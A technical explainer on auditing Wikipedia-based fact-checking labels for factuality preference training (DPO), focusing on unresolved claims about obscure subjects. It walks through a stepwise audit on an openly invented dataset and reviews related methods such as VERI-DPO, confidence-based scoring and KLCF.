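The dataset has one pair per prompt and about 20 claims per answer. The labeller checked the claims against Wikipedia and counted unresolved ones as false. There are 650 pairs about familiar subjects (famous people and common illnesses) and 350 about obscure ones (little-known people and rare diseases).

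### Step 1: Compare the unresolved shares

The labeller groups the prompts by popularity and field, then calculates what share of claims is unresolved in each group's preferred answers and in its rejected ones. Page views are a workable measure of popularity, and subjects without an article can form their own group.

| | Famous people | Common illnesses | Little-known people | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
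| Pairs | 400 | 250 | 200 | 150 |
| Unresolved in preferred answers | 10% | 18% | 35% | 45% |
| Unresolved in rejected answers | 14% | 22% | 62% | 60% |
| Pairs a second source reverses (step 2) | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 12 of 50 |

Preferred answers normally have a somewhat smaller share of unresolved claims than rejected ones, because count-as-false scoring penalises those claims. A wide gap is a warning sign if the shares of refuted claims hardly differ. For example, if the gap is wide for answers about little-known people, but Wikipedia refutes 1% of claims in the preferred answers and 2% in the rejected ones, the labels depend almost entirely on what Wikipedia leaves out.

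If several models wrote the answers, each model needs its own figures. Saeed and Razniewski found that 35.1% of Llama-3.3-70B's claims about Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia were unresolved, 12 percentage points more than for gpt-5-mini.

### Step 2: Rescore a sample with a second source

The labeller draws 50 pairs from each group at random and checks both answers in full against a second source. Web search suits the pairs about people, and a medical corpus suits those about diseases. The extracted claims and the judge model should stay the same, because changing either can also reverse which answer is preferred. When Amatya and colleagues had a different model regrade short answers to one set of questions, up to a third of the labels changed.

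The reversals in the table scale up to about 136 pairs across the whole dataset. About 100 of those pairs concern obscure subjects, which make up only 35% of the data. These estimates are rough, since a rate of 16 in 50 could be off by 13 percentage points either way.

A reversal shows that the label depends on the source, but it doesn't show which source is right. The labeller should therefore read some of the reversed pairs. It also helps to rerun the original check on the same sample to see how many pairs reverse by chance.

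### Step 3: Keep the pairs that hold under every rule

A pair is stable if the preferred answer has a higher share of supported claims and a lower share of refuted claims. The preferred answer then scores higher whether unresolved claims earn no, partial or full credit.

To see why, write s for S/N and r for R/N. The unresolved share is 1 − s − r, so an answer's score is

$$s + w(1-s-r) = (1-w)\,s + w\,(1-r)$$

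With subscript 1 for the preferred answer and 2 for the rejected one, the difference between their scores is

$$(1-w)(s_1-s_2) + w\,(r_2-r_1)$$

The first bracket is the difference at w = 0 and the second is the difference at w = 1. If both are positive, every weighted average of them is also positive, so checking the two extremes is enough.

The order also holds if unconfirmed claims are dropped. The score is then s/(s + r), which equals 1/(1 + r/s) when s is above zero, so it increases as s rises or r falls. If the rejected answer has no supported claims, it scores zero, which is still below the chosen answer's score.

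Answers without claims have no shares to compare, so the labeller should remove them first. Scoring them as zero can badly distort results. The model that Amatya and colleagues trained with FAITH often gave one-word answers to general instructions. Its precision was 10% when answers without claims were scored as zero and 78% when they were left out.

In the invented dataset, 365 of the 650 familiar pairs pass the test, but only 70 of the 350 obscure ones do. Training on these 435 pairs alone would reduce the obscure share of the data from 35% to 16%.

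Pairs in which neither answer has a refuted claim are common, and they fail the test. A looser test would also accept pairs with equal refuted shares. No rule would reverse such a pair, although contradiction-only scoring would tie it. But the looser test keeps many more wrong labels. In the earlier example of a detailed answer that loses to a cautious one, the source refutes one false claim in five. When the cautious answer has the higher supported share, the strict test keeps the wrong label 29% of the time and the looser test keeps it 80% of the time.

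The strict test still misorders some pairs because it gives unresolved claims the same credit in both answers. In that example, 88% of the detailed answer's unresolved claims are true, but only 56% of the cautious answer's are. The order is certain only if s₁ is greater than 1 − r₂. The preferred answer then has a larger share of true claims even if all its unresolved claims are false and all the other answer's are true. Few pairs about obscure subjects meet that condition.

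The sample from step 2 gives a rough check on the stable pairs. If it contains 20 stable pairs about obscure subjects and the second source reversed two of them, about seven of the 70 stable pairs may have the wrong label. If the rate is much higher, the labeller should send every pair in the group on to step 4.

### Step 4: Send the remaining pairs to another source

The other 565 pairs need every claim checked against the second source, which takes up to 22,600 checks. A claim now counts as supported if one source supports it and the other doesn't refute it. If the sources conflict and the labeller can't rank them, the claim is unresolved.

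The labeller then repeats the test, and another 250 pairs pass. Of these, 95 concern obscure subjects, and 40 of the 95 now have the opposite label. Without this step, the labeller would have had to discard those pairs or train on labels that the extra evidence reverses.

Sampling more answers can produce a usable pair for some of the remaining prompts. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and only one of them has to pass. But choosing from 45 pairs favours those that look stable by luck, so the chosen pair is worth checking against a second source.

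### Step 5: Have people check some unresolved claims

People with access to better sources, such as newspaper archives or specialist databases, look up a random sample of the claims that are still unresolved. They shouldn't know which answer won. The share they find to be true is an estimate of q, the credit that an unresolved claim deserves on average. For a sample of n claims, the 95% margin of error is about

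$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

With 100 claims and q near one half, this margin is about 10 percentage points either way, and halving it would take 400 claims. The formula assumes independent claims, so the labeller should take no more than one from each answer.

Half the sample should come from preferred answers and half from rejected ones. Each half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a difference of less than 20 points between them may be due to chance. If the difference is larger, a single credit for the whole group will favour one side.

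The fact-checkers won't be able to settle some claims either. Suppose they check 100 claims about little-known people and find 61 true and 20 false, but can't settle the other 19. The true share of the sample is between 61% and 80%, and allowing for sampling error, q could be from about 0.5 to 0.9. If they check 100 claims about rare diseases and find 34 true and 11 false, with 55 unsettled, the range for q is about 0.25 to 0.95, which is too wide to be useful.

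This step removes no pairs, but checking against Wikipedia cost Min and colleagues about 10 to 15 cents per claim, and searching archives for a single claim takes much longer.

### Step 6: Set a credit for each group or leave the pair out

The labeller rescores the remaining pairs at both ends of their group's range of w and keeps those whose order is the same at both. Each score changes linearly with w, so the order of these pairs is also the same everywhere in between.

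Of the three ten-claim answers A, B and E from the discussion of scoring rules, A scores higher than B when w is above 1/3. The whole range of w for little-known people is above 1/3, so the labeller keeps that pair. E scores higher than B only when w is above 2/3, which is inside the range, so the labeller leaves that pair out.

| | Famous people | Common illnesses | Little-known people | Rare diseases | All |
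|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable with Wikipedia (step 3) | 240 | 125 | 40 | 30 | 435 |
| Stable with a second source (step 4) | 90 | 65 | 50 | 45 | 250 |
| Kept with a group credit (step 6) | 50 | 40 | 65 | 0 | 155 |
| Left out | 20 | 20 | 45 | 75 | 160 |

The labeller loses 34% of the obscure pairs and 6% of the familiar ones, so the obscure share of the data falls from 35% to 27%. Most of the lost pairs are about rare diseases, where the range for q was too wide to recover any of them. Writing new prompts about rare diseases is better than repeating the surviving pairs, because repeating them would also give more weight to any mistakes they contain.

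### VERI-DPO: matching the amount of content

*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* describes VERI-DPO, a method for hospital summaries that builds similar safeguards into the selection of pairs. The method's checker is an 8-billion-parameter medical model further trained on claims that clinicians had labelled.

Its labels are easy to confuse with FActScore's. "Supported" means that the patient's record establishes the claim, "Not Supported" means that the record contradicts it, and "Not Addressed" means that the record doesn't settle it. For example, a claim that the patient had bypass surgery is Not Supported if the record documents a different operation. A claim that a blood reading improved after fluids is Not Addressed if the record lists readings without establishing the improvement.

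After scoring the summaries as described earlier, the method keeps only pairs that meet four rules:

1. The preferred summary scores at least two points more.
2. The summaries differ by no more than six claims.
3. The preferred summary has at most two predicted contradictions, and at most one high-confidence one.
4. The rejected summary has at least one high-confidence contradiction.

In a check on patients outside the training set, only 29% of the "high-confidence" contradiction flags were correct, and they caught 18% of the real contradictions. About 8% of all claims were contradictions, so the flags were still correct 3.6 times as often as random flags would be. These errors matter less when the method compares whole summaries, because the preferred summaries averaged 0.5 predicted contradictions and the rejected ones 4.8.

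Liu and colleagues tested the rules by training models on different pairs from the same 1,513 prompts, three times for each version. GPT-4o judged the claims.

| Pairs used for training | Contradicted claims | Supported claims per summary | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.4% | 13.1 | 0.018 |
| No limits on predicted contradictions (rules 3 and 4) | 7.1% | 13.9 | 0.008 |
| No controls on content, length or repetition | 8.6% | 12.4 | 0.090 |
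| Random pairs with random labels | 10.2% | 11.6 | 0.084 |

The controls on content, length and repetition helped. Without them, the preferred summaries in the training pairs had 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones, and the trained model repeated itself more. But removing rules 3 and 4 did no measurable harm, as judged by GPT-4o.

That matters for obscure subjects, because rule 4 requires the source to contradict something. Even with detailed patient records, the four rules together yielded pairs for only 70% of the 2,160 prompts. If the source refutes about 1% of claims, rule 4 could remove most of the data, so a labeller adapting the method should probably drop that rule.

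The method's advantage shrank on new data. On 1,000 patients from a later dataset, the share of claims that GPT-4o labelled as contradicted fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%. The share of unresolved claims also fell, from 7.2% to 4.8%, so the model hadn't simply replaced contradicted claims with unresolved ones. The number of claims per summary barely changed.

Wikipedia covers an obscure person far less fully than a patient's record covers a hospital stay. Rule 2 also matches biographies only on their number of claims, so one with 15 general statements could still be preferred to one with 15 specific facts.

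### Scoring claims by the model's own confidence

When no source covers a subject, a labeller could score each claim by the model's confidence in it. Tian and colleagues tried this alongside their Wikipedia-based method. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama 1 answered it 20 times. Software grouped the answers that meant the same thing. The share of answers in the largest group became the claim's score, and the average over all claims in a response became the response's score.

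The questions have to be precise. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might produce ten answers of "cello" and ten of "basketball". "Cello" would then score only 0.5, even if the model reliably gives that answer when asked which instrument he plays.

The score as Tian and colleagues describe it is also flawed, because the largest group of answers doesn't have to agree with the claim. If a biography calls Ma a flutist and the model answers "cello" 19 times out of 20, the false claim scores 0.95. Counting only the answers that agree with the claim would give it 0.05 or less.

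The method needs no searches, but it needs a lot of sampling. With 26 claims per biography, the training set of 2,960 biographies would take about 1.5 million short answers.

The next table compares models trained on the two kinds of pairs. Each cell gives the share of claims that FActScore marked correct, followed by the number of correct claims per answer. The starting model had been trained to imitate sample answers, but not for factuality.

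| | Starting model | Wikipedia-based pairs | Confidence-based pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 56.8% (13.8) | 81.2% (14.8) | 78.3% (10.6) |
| Llama 2, biographies | 70.1% (12.2) | 89.5% (17.1) | 84.6% (11.3) |
| Llama 1, medical | 63.0% (10.8) | 70.7% (10.9) | 64.2% (12.3) |
| Llama 2, medical | 63.5% (11.8) | 78.3% (12.5) | 70.4% (11.4) |

On biographies, confidence-based pairs produced at least three quarters of the accuracy gain that Wikipedia-based pairs did, but the models gave fewer correct facts than before. On medical questions, they produced less than half of the gain. The comparison somewhat favours the Wikipedia-based pairs, because FActScore both labelled those pairs and measured the results. More importantly, it covers only famous people and common illnesses, where a method that works without a source is least needed.

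Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) also relied on agreement between samples in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*. They compared the facts in several answers to the same question and preferred answers whose facts recurred. Across two models and two benchmarks, their method beat a strong method that uses outside supervision by an average of 1.95 points.

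### When the model is consistently wrong

Checking whether samples agree fails when a model repeats the same mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected errors that a model made in its most likely answer and repeated in all 15 further samples. They then tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, as Tian and colleagues' score does.

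A detector's score here is the chance that it rates a random correct answer as more reliable than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on errors that the model always repeated. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but the number of repeated ones stayed level or rose slightly.

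The study used trivia and science questions, so it doesn't show how common repeated errors are on obscure subjects. Other evidence suggests that confidence is a poor guide there. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which the model made more errors on less popular subjects without a proportionate drop in confidence.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers that models gave with near certainty on PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects. It ranked every possible first token of the reply by probability and recorded the rank of the correct answer's first token. The median rank was 42 for Mistral-7B and 16 for Qwen-8B, so twenty more samples would rarely include the correct answer.

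Asking the model to state its confidence may work better on short questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence scored 0.96 and 0.94 on the same kind of scale, while agreement with three further samples scored 0.77 and 0.79. But on 100 claims from biographies, stated confidence was only modestly higher for supported claims than for contradicted ones.

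A second model can catch some of the errors that the first one repeats. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. A labeller could therefore put the questions to a model from another family. However, if the second model lacks knowledge of the subject, its answers will also contradict true claims, so it is better to send a disputed claim to a human fact-checker than to mark it false.

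Suppose a model gives the botanist Elin Torvald's birth year as 1921 in 19 answers out of 20, when the correct year is 1912. Confidence scoring gives the wrong year a score of 0.95. The true claim that she taught in Tromsø may score only 0.3 if the model is less sure of it. An answer that repeats the wrong year and leaves out where she taught would then be labelled as preferred, and DPO would make the model more confident in the wrong year.

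### KLCF: rewarding what the base model already knows

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its method, KLCF, uses Wikipedia to find which facts a model can already state correctly, then rewards the model for stating them.

They sampled eight answers to each question from the base model, extracted the claims and checked them against a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. They then removed duplicates and minor points from the supported claims to make a checklist of about ten facts per question. They also trained a second model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true. During online training, an answer earns reward for covering the checklist, not contradicting it, and making claims that the second model rates as likely to be true. Computing these rewards needs no searches and took about an eighth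 as long as with FActScore.

KLCF raised Qwen2.5-14B's FActScore from 46.8% to 61.2% and increased the amount of supported detail. Without the checklist, when the truth estimates were the only reward, the score rose to 69.6%, but a measure of supported detail on one benchmark fell from 0.66 to 0.37.

Li and colleagues also used the rewards to label DPO pairs, taking the best and worst of eight answers to each question. Training on these KLCF pairs raised the starting model's score from 48.7% to 54.9%, compared with 53.0% for pairs ranked by FActScore. On a benchmark of questions about specific people, places and things, GPT-4.1 picked the KLCF-trained model's answers over the starting model's 57% of the time, compared with 47% for the model trained on FActScore pairs. The difference in accuracy between the two methods is small, but the KLCF pairs didn't make the answers less appealing.

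The weak point is what happens to unresolved claims. Li and colleagues left them out of both the checklist and the second model's training data. The published counts for the 7-billion-parameter model show how much this removes:

| Source of questions | Unresolved share of all claims | Refuted share of settled claims |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions (ELI5) | 15% | 5% |
| Specific people, places and things (LongFact-Gen) | 22% | 8% |
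| Wikipedia articles (LongWiki-Gen) | 38% | 21% |

KLCF therefore discards the largest share of claims from the question set on which the base model is least accurate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the base model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes, and they check claims against Wikipedia to prevent this. That check can't catch mistakes on points Wikipedia doesn't cover.

For Elin Torvald, the checklist would probably include her nationality, profession and university. It couldn't include her teaching post, even if all eight answers mentioned it, because her article doesn't. If the model mentions the post during training, the reward depends on the second model's estimate. That model was 82% to 83% accurate at telling supported claims from refuted ones, but Li and colleagues didn't test it on claims that Wikipedia left unresolved. The claims people check in step 5 of the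 audit would provide such a test.
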